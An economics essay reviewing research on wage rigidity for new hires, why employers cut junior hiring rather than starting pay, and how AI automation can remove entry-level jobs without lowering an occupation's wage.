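Pissarides did not think that rigid wages explain why hiring collapses in recessions, because the evidence at the time showed that new hires' pay was quite flexible. In 1985 the economist Mark Bils compared American men who stayed in their jobs with men who changed jobs between 1966 and 1980. When unemployment was one percentage point higher, real hourly pay was about 0.6% lower for white men who stayed and 3% lower for those who moved. Later studies found similar results, and Pissarides took 3% as the consensus for new hires. If that is right, falling demand for beginners should lower their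 starting pay fairly quickly.

### Better jobs or better pay

A worker who moves from a café to a better-paid job in an insurance office gets a pay rise even if neither employer has changed its wages. People make such moves more often when jobs are plentiful, so the average job-changer's pay rises more in a boom than in a recession, even if the wage for each job stays the same.

Gertler, Huckfeldt and Trigari (2020), in *Unemployment Fluctuations, Match Quality, and the Wage Cyclicality of New Hires*, tested whether this accounts for the earlier findings. They used a Census Bureau survey that interviewed the same households every four months between 1990 and 2012. They first repeated Bils's analysis and got similar results, then separated men who moved straight from one job to another from men hired out of unemployment. They reasoned that someone without a job will take much the same kind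 of job in good times and bad, so changes in this group's pay should mostly reflect changes in what employers offer. Only the men who moved directly between jobs had pay that was clearly more sensitive to unemployment than the pay of men who stayed in the same job.

The table compares the estimates. Each figure is the percentage by which real hourly pay is lower when unemployment is one point higher.

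| | People who stay in their jobs | New hires |
|---|---|---|
| Bils, white American men, 1966–80 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Gertler and colleagues, American men, 1990–2012 | 0.4 | 2.3 from another job, 0.9 from unemployment |

The 0.9 estimate is uncertain. It adds about 0.4 that applies to everyone to an extra 0.4 or so, and that extra part has a margin of error of about 1.3 either way, so the data are consistent with no extra flexibility or with a good deal of it. The difference between the two kinds of hire is clearer in a second version of the analysis, which compares each man's pay with his own average instead of with his previous pay. Gertler and colleagues also mention a working paper by Hahn and colleagues that used employer records from eleven states and found that the two groups' pay was about equally sensitive. Gertler and colleagues argue that their own estimates are more reliable, partly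 because they have better information on wages and on the timing of job changes.

Grigsby and colleagues compared people who moved from one ADP client to another with people who had stayed at the new employer throughout, were in the same five-year age group and had been at the same point in the national pay distribution a year earlier. If firms held down newcomers' pay in bad times while protecting their own staff, newcomers should have done worse relative to their matches in the recession of 2008–10. Their pay growth relative to their matches was only about 0.2 percentage points lower in the recession than in the recovery of 2012–16. The published article concludes that new hires' base pay is about as flexible as that of existing workers.

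In the ADP records, 38% of job-changers had lower base pay a year later, and their average loss was 18.5%. But most of them had moved to jobs that paid less, which is different from an employer lowering the pay for a given job.

Pay can be flexible for both current staff and new hires. *Cyclical Labor Costs Within Jobs* (Schaefer and Singleton, 2019) tracked pay within the same jobs in the United Kingdom and found that real hourly wages fell 2.6% for each one-point rise in unemployment, for both new hires and job-stayers. British firms made substantial real pay cuts in response to the Great Recession. The American pattern is therefore not inevitable, at least for real pay.

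The American studies of individuals also leave out workers in their first job, because they measure how a person's pay changes from one job to the next. Grigsby and colleagues state that they cannot identify new entrants to the labour market in the ADP data. The evidence on how flexibly employers set new hires' pay therefore excludes a 22-year-old graduate starting a first job as a junior accountant.

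### The same job, advertised again

One way around this is to follow the same job over time. Hazell and Taska (2025) do so in *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires*, using online job advertisements that Burning Glass Technologies collected from some 40,000 websites. They define a job as a particular title at a particular workplace with pay quoted in a particular way, such as by the hour. Each time the employer advertises the job again, they compare the posted wage (the pay stated in the advertisement) with the previous one. For example, a branch of a hospital group in St. Cloud, Minnesota, advertised for a health unit coordinator in 21 different quarters over seven years. It changed the hourly rate only occasionally, and every change was an increase.

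Tracking advertised pay for the same job over time requires unusually complete advertisements. In the working-paper version, Hazell and Taska (2023) began with 257 million vacancies posted between January 2010 and June 2020. Only 46 million gave any pay, and only 17 million gave a single figure rather than a range. Of those, 9 million also had a job title and an identifiable workplace. After averaging pay within each quarter and keeping only jobs advertised in more than one quarter, they had 3 million observations, or about 0.8% of American vacancies.

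The next difficulty is that employers don't advertise every job every quarter. If a job is advertised at $15 in January and not again until October, at $15.50, the wage rose at some point in between, but it may have changed more than once. Hazell and Taska used a method from research on shop prices. They assumed that every job in a broad occupation has the same constant chance of a wage change each quarter, and calculated the chance that best fits the pattern of observed and missing wages.

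Hazell and Taska find that a job's posted wage has about a 17% chance of changing each quarter, so it typically lasts five to six quarters, similar to the six quarters for job-stayers' base pay. The chance of a rise was about 12% a quarter and the chance of a fall about 4%. They describe rises as four times as likely as falls in their introduction and three times as likely in their conclusion. Cuts made up 23% of the wage changes, so the ratio is between three and four. The pattern remains when they leave out the bottom quarter of jobs, so low-wage jobs near the legal minimum don't explain it.

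A posted wage has only a 4% chance of being cut each quarter, but that is about four times the 0.9% chance that Grigsby and colleagues find for the base pay of workers who stay in their jobs. Hazell and Taska regard new hires' and existing workers' pay as similarly rigid, partly because about a quarter of the changes in workers' total pay, including bonuses and overtime, are also cuts. Posted wages look noticeably more flexible than base pay alone, where cuts make up about 5% of changes. Some of the difference probably arises because 40% of the advertisements quote total pay rather than base pay.

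### When unemployment rises

How often wages change says little about whether they respond to falling demand, so Hazell and Taska also matched each pair of advertisements to the change in the state's unemployment rate between the two dates. They let the response differ between good times and bad. On top of the pay growth that all states had in common in a quarter, their preferred estimate is:

- when unemployment rises, posted pay changes by −0.05% for each point
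- when unemployment falls, posted pay changes by +1.73% for each point

If unemployment in a state rises by two points, the posted wage for a typical job there is only 0.1% lower than it would otherwise have been, whereas a two-point fall leaves it about 3.5% higher. Employers therefore raise starting pay when workers become scarce but barely lower it when workers become plentiful.

Earlier research could not detect this asymmetry because it used the average pay of all new hires. That average changes whenever the mix of jobs does, and the number of low-wage openings varies a lot in the data. Hazell and Taska found that the margin of error is about twenty times as wide with average pay as with the pay for each job. The same problem affects the AI payroll study's chart of starting pay, which shows averages for broad groups of occupations.

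The sample is small and leans towards retail and transport and away from health care. Most of its jobs pay by the hour, so junior analysts and programmers are a small part of it. Hazell and Taska checked whether the main weaknesses affected the results. Reweighting the sample to match the national mix of occupations or states made little difference, and neither did adding advertisements with a pay range change the results much. The pattern was similar in each of five broad groups of occupations.

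Actual starting pay could also be more flexible than posted wages if employers offered successful applicants less than they advertised when unemployment was high. But a survey cited by Hazell and Taska found that between 30% and 65% of new hires accept the pay on offer without bargaining, and posted wages were just as rigid in occupations where bargaining is rare. Employers could avoid an open cut by creating a lower-paid job title, but average posted pay across all the jobs at a workplace was about as rigid as pay for a single title.

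The most serious limitation is that the main downturn in the data is the start of the pandemic, which was short and unusual. Many people stopped looking for work because they feared infection or received generous benefits, and a shrinking supply of workers would hold wages up even if wages were not rigid. Hazell and Taska tried to isolate falls in demand. When they used only data from before 2020, posted pay fell by about 0.3% for each one-percentage-point rise in unemployment. When they predicted each state's unemployment from how its industries were doing nationally, the fall was about 0.5%, with a margin of error that just includes zero. A test based on oil prices was too imprecise to help. These falls are small, but their preferred estimate, which shows almost no fall, may slightly overstate how rigid wages are.

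The study's data also stop in June 2020, about four months after the recession began. An employer who reviews a wage about every five quarters would probably not have changed it by then, even if they planned to lower it at the next review. So the study is good evidence that starting pay doesn't drop in the first months of a slump, but weaker evidence about what happens when demand for a kind of worker declines for three years or more, as may have happened to young people in exposed occupations since 2022.

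### What inflation does to a frozen wage

Nominal wage rigidity matters less over time because inflation reduces what an unchanged wage can buy. If prices rise 3% a year for three years, a wage that stays the same loses about 8.5% of its purchasing power. A $50,000 salary would then buy what about $45,800 bought at the start.

The table shows how much real pay falls at three hypothetical inflation rates if the wage stays the same. The last column covers the same period as the AI payroll figures, November 2022 to June 2026.

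| Inflation | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 11.1% | 13.1% |

The textbook benchmark was a fall of about 6% in young workers' relative pay. With 3% inflation, an employer could cut real pay by that much by freezing nominal pay for just over two years. Over the whole period, keeping real pay level would have taken raises of about 11% in total, so an employer could have given raises totaling 4.5% and still cut real pay by 6%, or about 1.7% a year, without lowering anyone's nominal pay.

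Employers had many chances to cut real starting pay by leaving posted wages unchanged. If posted wages still change as often as they did in the 2010s, only about 7% would have stayed the same for the whole period. At 3% inflation, a wage left unchanged for five or six quarters loses about 4% of its value, and an employer who then skipped the next change would have cut real starting pay by more than 7%. Freezing pay is not unusual, since about a third of workers who stay in their jobs get no raise in a given year.

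If employers wanted to cut pay but merely froze it, real pay should have fallen by the rate of inflation each year. A 6% real cut would have taken about two years, and a 10% cut about three and a half. But in the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, no group of job-stayers has lost more than about 2% in real terms on average, whereas frozen pay would have lost almost 7% even at 2% inflation.

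If employers wanted a much larger pay cut, it would take longer to achieve through inflation. Suppose young people can't easily switch occupations and the elasticity of supply is only 1. The 19% shortfall in young workers' jobs would then require a 19% cut in their relative pay, which would take about seven years of frozen pay at 3% inflation. Employers' refusal to cut nominal pay would still be holding wages up in 2026. But then pay for young workers in exposed jobs should have been frozen throughout. Their average real pay stayed flat, which rules that out for most of them too.

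Real rigidity could keep real pay level indefinitely, but the evidence for it is weaker. A third of Americans who stay in the same job get no raise in a given year, so they lose purchasing power whenever prices rise, and British employers made large real cuts after 2008. Hazell and Taska found that posted pay was rigid after they adjusted it for regional prices. But their estimates compare regions in the same quarter, so they mostly leave out national inflation. The estimates show that real starting pay hardly falls in a region where unemployment has risen, and they can't show whether employers raise it to keep up with national inflation.

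Employers may also tie beginners' pay to everyone else's. Grigsby and colleagues found that the pay of newcomers moved almost exactly in step with that of similar existing staff at the same firm. If that also holds for first jobs, a firm that gives its experienced accountants raises of 3% or 4% a year to keep them would raise its starting salary by about as much, even while hiring fewer beginners. Beginners' real pay could then stay level and keep pace with older workers' pay for as long as the firm continued to do this.

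## Why would an employer hire fewer beginners instead of paying them less?

An employer who needs less entry-level work could lower starting pay and keep hiring almost as many people. Economists have several theories of why employers don't, but most began as explanations of why firms avoid cutting current employees' pay. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell largely because firms hired fewer of them, so a theory helps here only if it also applies to new hires.

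### Morale and fairness

According to the St. Louis Fed's *Cutting Workers' Pay Isn't Worth the Savings, Says Economist* (1999), Yale economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 330 people, including business managers, union leaders, labour lawyers and counsellors of the unemployed. Managers expected a pay cut to hurt morale so much that the lost productivity would outweigh the savings.

Bewley (2003) writes in *Labor Market Behavior* that employees whose pay is cut blame the employer for their lower standard of living. They also feel insulted, because they expect regular raises and take a cut as a sign that the employer is dissatisfied with them, even when everyone's pay falls. Routine work doesn't slow down much, but employees do less of what no job description lists, such as helping a colleague, suggesting a simpler procedure or doing a good job unsupervised. Unhappy staff also leave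 once other jobs become easier to find.

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen modeled a similar idea in 1990. In their model, workers make a full effort if they earn at least the wage they consider fair, and below that wage their effort falls in proportion to pay. Someone who considers $50,000 fair and earns $45,000 does 90% of the work, so paying 10% less doesn't reduce the employer's cost per unit of work.

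In *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin* (2023), Steven Davis and Pawel Krolikowski review evidence from real workplaces. In one experiment, people hired to catalogue library books worked much more slowly when they were paid less than originally offered, but no faster when they were paid more. At a Firestone tyre plant in Illinois, defects rose around the time the company announced that it would demand lower pay and benefits, months before any change took effect. But when American airlines cut pilots' pay by between 8% and 33% after 2001, punctuality fell only slightly and briefly, and not at all at bankrupt airlines.

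The pilots could see that their employers were in trouble. Bewley's managers also said that staff accept a cut that clearly saves jobs or the company. Other research finds that people consider pay cuts acceptable if they prevent losses but not if they merely raise profits. If a healthy firm paid its junior analysts less because AI now does part of their work, the cut would look like one made merely to raise profits.

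Little of this applies directly to a new recruit, who has no previous wage at the firm. The library workers are the closest case because they were new, but they had expected more money. A graduate who knows from the start that a job pays $42,000 has no broken promise to resent. Concerns about morale can keep starting pay from falling only if recruits compare their pay with someone else's.

### Comparisons with current staff

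According to Bewley, recruits compare their pay with their colleagues' mainly in full-time jobs that people treat as careers, including most office and technical work. Starting pay in these jobs depends mainly on the firm's internal pay structure, and most firms avoid paying newcomers on a lower scale than existing staff. Newcomers on a lower scale are glad of the job at first but become disgruntled when they find out that their colleagues are paid more. In short-term and part-time jobs that need little training, people hardly know what their colleagues earn, and employers lower the pay of new hires freely.

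Junior accountants, analysts and programmers belong to the career group, so this theory best fits flat starting pay in exposed occupations. It would also explain why Grigsby and colleagues found that newcomers' pay changed along with that of similar staff at the same firm.

The savings from a lower starting salary are also small, and they shrink as a firm hires fewer people. Suppose a firm used to hire ten beginners a year at $45,000 and now wants five. Offering them 5% less would save $11,250 a year, a quarter of one beginner's salary. That is too little to justify a policy that could upset every junior employee who hears about it.

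Bewley's account does not easily explain one of Hazell and Taska's results. Many of the jobs in their advertisements were hourly jobs in retail and transport, where the managers Bewley interviewed said starting pay moves freely, yet posted wages there barely fell when unemployment rose. Either employers have become less willing to lower starting pay since Bewley's interviews in the early 1990s, or something other than fairness between colleagues kept starting pay from falling.

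Fairness between colleagues also becomes a weaker constraint over time. Workers move up the pay scale as they gain experience, so an employer can gradually lower the whole scale, including starting pay, while cutting almost nobody's pay. Three and a half years is long enough for some of this to happen. The constraint lasts longer if the firm has to keep raising the whole scale to retain its experienced workers.

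A Swedish tax reform offers a test of whether young people's pay can move separately from their colleagues'. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) examines a large cut in the payroll tax that employers pay for young workers. Youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, but young people's pay did not change relative to that of slightly older workers who didn't qualify. Competition between firms for these cheaper workers should have raised their relative pay. Employers' reluctance to pay similar colleagues differently would explain this well. But the reform raised demand for young workers, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when demand falls. Unions also have far more influence on pay in Sweden than in the United States.

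Company-wide pay scales extend the same constraint across workplaces. Davis and Krolikowski cite research by Hazell and colleagues, who found that many firms with several sites set entry-level pay with little regard to local conditions. This could explain why starting pay doesn't fall in a state where unemployment has risen. It explains less about AI, which affects an occupation across the whole country, because a firm with one national rate can lower it everywhere at once. National rates also weaken Hazell and Taska's evidence a little, because they compare states, and a firm with a national rate would look rigid in their data even if it cut that rate. A national scale could still protect beginners' pay in exposed jobs if it covers unexposed jobs too, for example when a company pays all its graduate trainees the same.

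### Paying extra for effort and quality

Some employers may pay more than they need to because higher pay is good for business. Economists call this an efficiency wage. The best-known version, by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz in 1984, starts from the difficulty of watching everyone at work. An employer who pays well makes the job worth keeping, so workers avoid slacking for fear of losing it. The lowest wage that has this effect is

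*w* = *b* + *g* · [1 + (*r* + *s*/*u*) / *k*]

where *b* is income while out of work, *g* is what the effort costs the worker in money terms, *r* is the interest rate, *s* is the chance that the job ends anyway in a given period, *u* is the unemployment rate and *k* is the chance that the employer catches someone slacking.

The wage in this formula is high enough that more people want the job than can get it, but it still falls when jobs become scarce, because workers then have more to lose by being fired. Suppose 3% of jobs end each month, employers catch half of all slackers each month, and the effort of working is equivalent to losing $500 a month. If unemployment doubles from 4% to 8%, the required wage drops by $375 a month. So if entry-level jobs have become harder to find, employers should be able to pay beginners less. The model helps explain why wages are high, but it doesn't explain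 why they would stay high when demand for beginners drops.

Econlib (2013) quotes figures from Bewley's book on the interviews, where 87% of the employers asked said the theory did not apply to them, 8% said it applied in some cases and 4% endorsed it. Managers told Bewley that threats antagonise people, and that staff soon get used to higher pay and feel entitled to it. But Bewley suspects that the theory fits some low-skilled jobs that are easy to supervise.

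Managers did think higher pay raised productivity in one way, by attracting and keeping better people. This applies fully to new hires, and it may matter most for beginners, since employers have little else to judge them by. Suppose a beginner earns $45,000 and does work worth $55,000. Offering 5% less saves $2,250, but if the people who accept the lower offer produce 4% less, the firm loses $2,200 worth of work, almost all of what it saved.

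But this theory doesn't predict flat pay for long either. When many firms hire fewer graduates, strong applicants have fewer offers, so a firm can attract the same people for less money. The theory does explain why no firm wants to be the first to cut pay, because the best graduates would choose rivals that hadn't.

Employers are also wary of applicants who seem overqualified. Bewley found that recruiters for career jobs usually turn down people who used to earn at least 20% more than the job pays, because they expect them to be unhappy and to leave as soon as they can. An analyst with three years' experience who offers to do a junior's job for junior pay may therefore be unable to undercut junior applicants.

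### Insiders, unions and legal minimums

Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower argue that people who already have jobs (insiders) keep wages up at the expense of those who don't (outsiders). Insiders can demand higher wages than outsiders would accept because the firm would have to pay to recruit and train replacements, and the remaining staff could refuse to cooperate with lower-paid newcomers.

The interviews and surveys provide little evidence that this explanation applies to American workers without a union. Bewley found that the main resistance to pay cuts comes from employers, not their staff. Insiders may have more influence over beginners than over other recruits, since beginners depend on experienced colleagues to teach them, but this is conjecture.

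Union contracts can protect insiders from pay cuts. Of the people in Davis and Krolikowski's survey who lost union jobs, 45% said that their contract ruled out a pay cut. Few young Americans in exposed occupations have such a contract.

Minimum wages matter even less at current pay levels. Under 1% of the people in the survey who had lost their jobs thought the minimum wage had prevented a pay cut, and only 4% earned less than 1.05 times the minimum. A full-time year at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour pays $15,080, a third of the $45,000 that the beginner in these examples earns. The minimum would matter only if the value of a beginner's work collapsed.

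### Workers who would have taken less

Davis and Krolikowski (2025) give the best evidence that workers' willingness to accept less is not enough to bring pay down. They surveyed people in Illinois who had just begun to receive unemployment insurance in late 2018, when unemployment was low. They asked each person who did not expect to be rehired whether they would have stayed in their job for another 12 months with a randomly chosen pay cut of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%. Sixty percent said they would have accepted a 5% cut, more than half a 10% cut, and a third a 25% cut.

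The answers seem to have been sincere. People who said yes to a pay cut went on to accept lower pay in their next jobs, on average, than those who said no.

Fewer than 3% of the people Davis and Krolikowski surveyed had discussed a cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employer before losing their job, and only 7 of 2,567 had raised the subject themselves. When asked why their employer had not raised it, nearly four in ten didn't know, and over a third thought a cut would not have saved the job. Only 8% mentioned morale, and another 8% said the best workers would have left. Of the people who refused a hypothetical cut, 38% said it would have felt like an insult.

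Employers put more weight on morale. Davis and Krolikowski cite a Danish survey by Bertheau and colleagues in which 73% of firms said lower base pay would damage morale. A few angry employees may be enough to worry a manager, as at Firestone, even when most staff would accept a pay cut.

Davis and Krolikowski estimate that a pay cut acceptable to both sides could have prevented roughly a quarter of the layoffs. The estimate relies on workers' guesses about what their employers would have accepted, and only 9% of those invited took part. If a pay cut could not have saved the job of anyone who didn't know the reason, the share would be about a tenth, the lower bound in another version of the paper (Davis and Krolikowski 2023).

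The survey covers layoffs, not hiring. A low offer should offend an applicant less than a pay cut offends an existing employee, so hiring at lower pay ought to be easier. But beginners have even less room to bargain. A worker facing a layoff can at least suggest a pay cut, while a graduate can't offer to work for less in a job the firm never advertised.

Hiring fewer people is also the least painful way for an employer to adjust. One reason managers gave Bewley for preferring layoffs to pay cuts was that "layoffs get the misery out the door". Hiring less causes no such misery inside the firm and requires no severance pay. It also saves the full cost of each unfilled position, including benefits, desk space and supervision, whereas Bewley found that pay cuts can seldom exceed 20%.

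Lower wages would not persuade many firms to keep hiring as many beginners as before. Bewley points out that wages are a small part of most firms' marginal costs, so cutting pay hardly helps a firm lower its prices and sell more. Published estimates also show that labour demand responds weakly to pay. In a textbook market, this weak response makes pay fall further when demand drops, but for a single employer that sets its own wages, a pay cut achieves little.

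### When no pay cut is large enough

All these explanations assume that some lower wage would make the beginner worth hiring. With AI, that wage may be lower than an employer could legally or realistically pay. Suppose that supervising the beginner who does $55,000 worth of work a year costs $10,000. The firm then breaks even at a wage of $45,000. If AI takes over $35,000 of that work, the remaining $20,000 still needs the same supervision, so the break-even wage falls to $10,000. That is below the $15,080 that a full-time worker earns at the federal minimum wage, and many states have higher minimums.

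| Value of the work AI takes over | Value of the work left | Break-even wage | Cut from $45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $55,000 | $45,000 | 0% |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | 11% |
| $11,250 | $43,750 | $33,750 | 25% |
| $20,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 | 44% |
| $29,920 | $25,080 | $15,080 | 66% |
| $35,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 78% |

The largest pay cut in the Illinois survey was 25%, and only a third of people would have accepted it. In this example, a cut that large becomes necessary once AI takes over a fifth of the beginner's work. The legal minimum wage rules out hiring once AI takes over about 54% of the work, but employers would probably stop hiring well before then because few graduates would accept a wage close to the minimum.

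In the example, AI is free. If AI cost $5,000 a year to do the $35,000 of work, the firm would pay a person up to $5,000 for that work. The break-even wage would then be $15,000, still just below the minimum wage.

A more important assumption is that the beginner has nothing else to do. AI has taken over 64% of the work by value, which would leave most of the week free. If the beginner could fill that time with tasks worth half as much, the break-even wage would be $27,500, which is a 39% cut but legal. If the new tasks were as valuable as the old ones, the wage would not need to fall at all. So whether hiring stops depends heavily on how much useful work is left for a beginner.

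Managers' answers suggest that whether a firm hires fewer beginners depends on the type of task. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that their firm needed extra capacity, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. A randomly chosen half read that the work was standardised, such as data maintenance or simple research. The others read that it required judgement and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations.

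The average answer was about 3.2 for standardised work and half a point lower for complex work. Firms that already used more kinds of AI were more willing to use it in place of a beginner. When asked separately, 31% of managers expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, compared with 25% for experienced staff, though over 60% expected no effect on either. These answers describe intentions rather than actual hiring. The scenario left out pay, so it is unclear whether managers would have answered differently if beginners were paid less.

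The break-even example explains why some jobs disappear without a pay cut, but it doesn't fully explain why pay doesn't fall in the jobs that remain. Graduates who can't find work at firms that have automated would apply to firms that haven't, and the extra competition should lower pay there. For pay to stay flat, these firms must also be reluctant to offer less, or the graduates must have gone into other occupations.

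### Beginners who pay for their training

Many employers hire beginners more for what they will be able to do later than for what they produce now. Such an employer could afford to lose money on a beginner for a while, so the break-even calculation would be too pessimistic. But as the economist Gary Becker pointed out, much of what a beginner learns is useful to other firms too, and a rival can hire the trained employee without having paid for the training.

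Professional firms have long had juniors cover the cost of their own training through their work. *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that charges clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The fees exceed the associate's salary, so the firm recovers the cost of training as it goes. The associate accepts lower pay than the work would justify because the experience will be valuable later.

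AI that reviews contracts does the work that used to pay for beginners' training. In the example above, a firm that kept paying $45,000 for a beginner whose break-even wage had fallen to $10,000 would lose $35,000 a year, or $70,000 over two years. If the trained employee then earned the firm $15,000 a year more than their salary, the firm would need almost five years to recover the loss. A rival could hire the employee away at any time by adding part of that $15,000 to their salary. The beginner could cover the cost by working for $10,000 a year, but that is illegal for a full-time job and hardly anyone could live on it.

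Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model how this affects careers. AI does the simplest work, so a junior has to know more before being useful to the firm. AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives the firm more reason to train them. If a fully trained person produces more than about 2.72 times (Euler's number) as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. For example, if AI alone can produce $40,000 worth of work a year, a trained person would need to produce about $109,000. Below that threshold, training gets shorter, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could end such careers.

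*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows how the number of entry-level jobs can fall while pay stays the same. In Ide's model, novices do routine tasks for an expert and acquire that expert's skill, so they accept lower pay from better experts. They have no savings, and they can't borrow because a lender can't repossess what they have learned. Pay therefore can't go below zero. The best experts pay nothing and still have more applicants than jobs. When machines take over more of the tasks, these experts take on fewer novices, and pay stays at zero as long as applicants still outnumber jobs.

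Even free labour may not be cheap enough. Ide shows that an expert of skill *q* prefers machines to unpaid novices when

*q* · *h*<sup>*N*</sup> · [(*m*/*h*)<sup>*I*</sup> − 1] > *ρ* · *I*

*N* is the number of routine tasks, *I* is the number that machines can do, *h* is the productivity of novices at a task, *m* is the productivity of machines at a task, and *ρ* is the cost of a machine. The left side is the extra output from using machines, and the right side is what they cost.

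Suppose an expert needs three novices, and a $20,000 machine can do the work of one of them 20% better (*N* = 3, *I* = 1, *h* = 1, *m* = 1.2). An expert who would produce $150,000 with three unpaid novices would produce $180,000 with two unpaid novices and the machine, or $160,000 after paying for the machine. The machine is worth buying for any expert who would produce more than $100,000 with three novices. The most productive experts therefore have the strongest reason to replace novices, even if the novices would work for free.

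Almost no junior jobs in the American payroll data are unpaid. Ide suggests interpreting zero pay more loosely, as very long hours relative to pay, and gives the example of junior investment bankers who work 100 to 110 hours a week and so have little more to offer in exchange for their training. In the model, every novice also stays employed, because those who lose a place with a leading expert find one with a less skilled expert, so the model alone can't explain a fall in total entry-level employment.

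The training models fit law, consulting and finance better than customer service. Customer service is also among the most exposed occupations, but beginners have much less to learn there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has also fallen behind in exposed jobs that need no degree, which usually offer less prospect of a much better-paid career. In those jobs, the simpler break-even calculation is a more likely reason employers hire fewer beginners.

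## Can automation remove entry-level jobs without lowering an occupation's wage?

The break-even example includes only the work that AI takes away from a beginner. The rest of the job may also change in value, because people who no longer do the easy parts have more time for the hard ones. An occupation could then lose many workers without its pay falling, even if employers changed wages freely.

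From the 1980s, computers took over much of the routine work in offices and factories. Employment shrank in the occupations that had done most of that work, but wages in those occupations did not consistently fall. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that pay depended on which tasks computers took over.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and each worker has to do all the tasks that machines can't. Most professionals file their own travel claims, for example, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. Tasks differ in the expertise they require, meaning the knowledge and training a person needs to do them. Someone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, so the hardest task left to people determines who can enter the occupation.

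Suppose an accounts office buys software that records transactions. Its clerks spend more of the day tracing discrepancies, which is harder and more valuable work, so their pay rises. People who can only record transactions no longer qualify, so employment falls. In a warehouse, software might instead take over the hardest parts of the clerks' job, such as working out prices and stock levels, and leave them to count and shelve boxes. Almost anyone can do that, so employment grows and pay falls. In both cases pay and employment move in opposite directions because automation has changed how many people can do the job, whereas a fall in demand would lower both.

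The model also shows that losing simple tasks doesn't guarantee higher pay. In an occupation with *L* workers, the wage is

*w* = [(*Y*/*L*) · (1 − *a*) · *m*<sup>*a*(*λ* − 1)</sup>]<sup>1/(*λ* − *a*(*λ* − 1))</sup>

where *Y* is the economy's total output, *a* is the share of the occupation's tasks that machines do, *m* is how much of a task a dollar of machine time completes, and *λ* is how strongly buyers respond when an occupation's work gets cheaper. Choose units so that *Y*/*L* is 1. Before automation the wage is then 1, and a dollar of labour completes one unit of a task.

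Suppose machines now do half the tasks, with *Y* and *L* unchanged and *λ* at 4, the value in Autor and Thompson's illustration. If a dollar of machine time does five times as much as a dollar of labour did, the wage doubles. If it does only 1.5 times as much, the wage falls by about 3%, because the saving is too small to offset the work people lose. The model assumes that machines are cheap enough for the wage to rise. The wage keeps rising until machines can do the occupation's hardest task, then drops at once to the wage in jobs open to anyone.

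### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson used the wording of official job descriptions to measure how much expertise each task requires. Specialists coin words for things that they discuss often and other people rarely do, so a description full of rare words that belong to one field probably refers to specialised work. "Elasticity" is one example because it mostly appears in economics. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it appears in writing about law, medicine and literature, so it is a poor sign of expertise.

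Each word has a score in a frequency guide compiled from American school and college texts:

score = 10 · (log<sub>10</sub> *U* + 4)

*U* is roughly how often the word appears per million words, adjusted for how evenly it is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61, while "luminance", which is about a thousand times rarer, scores 30.5. Autor and Thompson subtract the score from 100, so that a higher number means more expertise. They average the results over the words in each task, then over the tasks in each occupation.

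The method makes some mistakes. Few texts mention mops, so "mop" looks fairly specialised. The researchers limit such errors with a list of 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know. Physicists' work can look ordinary because its descriptions use plain words such as "testing" and "materials". Executives have vague duties, such as improving efficiency, and among managers a higher score goes with lower pay. Across all 303 occupations, though, the measure predicts pay well. In 2018, an occupation one standard deviation higher on the scale paid about 36% more, or 19% more than occupations with a similar share of graduates.

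Autor and Thompson then compared the government's job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. They used a language model to turn each description into numbers that represent its meaning, and matched descriptions whose numbers were close, because the two sets describe the same tasks in different words. Unmatched tasks from 1977 had disappeared, and unmatched tasks from 2018 were new.

### Four decades of evidence

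The paper's main example is accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine record-keeping in 1980. Computers took over mostly simple tasks from accounting clerks but mostly expert tasks from inventory clerks.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |
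| Workers, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |

The 39% rise overstates how well accounting clerks did, because average real pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter over the same period. Relative to that average, accounting clerks' pay rose roughly 10% and inventory clerks' pay fell about 30%. These figures are the fairer ones to use because the model's predictions are about relative pay.

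Across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson find that a rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with an 18% rise in pay, compared with similar occupations. Few occupations changed that much. A rise a tenth as large went with about 1.8% higher pay and 5% lower employment. The number of tasks has a separate effect, which works like a change in demand. When an occupation lost a tenth of its tasks and its expertise was unchanged, its pay was about 3% lower and its employment 13% lower.

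Together, these estimates show how an occupation can lose jobs while its pay stays level. File clerks lost 13% of their tasks after 1977, including operating keypunch machines. The lost tasks were simple, so their removal raised the occupation's expertise score by 0.23 standard deviations. By these estimates, the loss of tasks should have lowered pay by about 4%, and the higher expertise should have raised it by about the same amount. Both changes should also have lowered employment, by about 26% in total. These figures leave out the tasks that file clerks gained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a similar offset between AI's opposing effects may explain flat pay.

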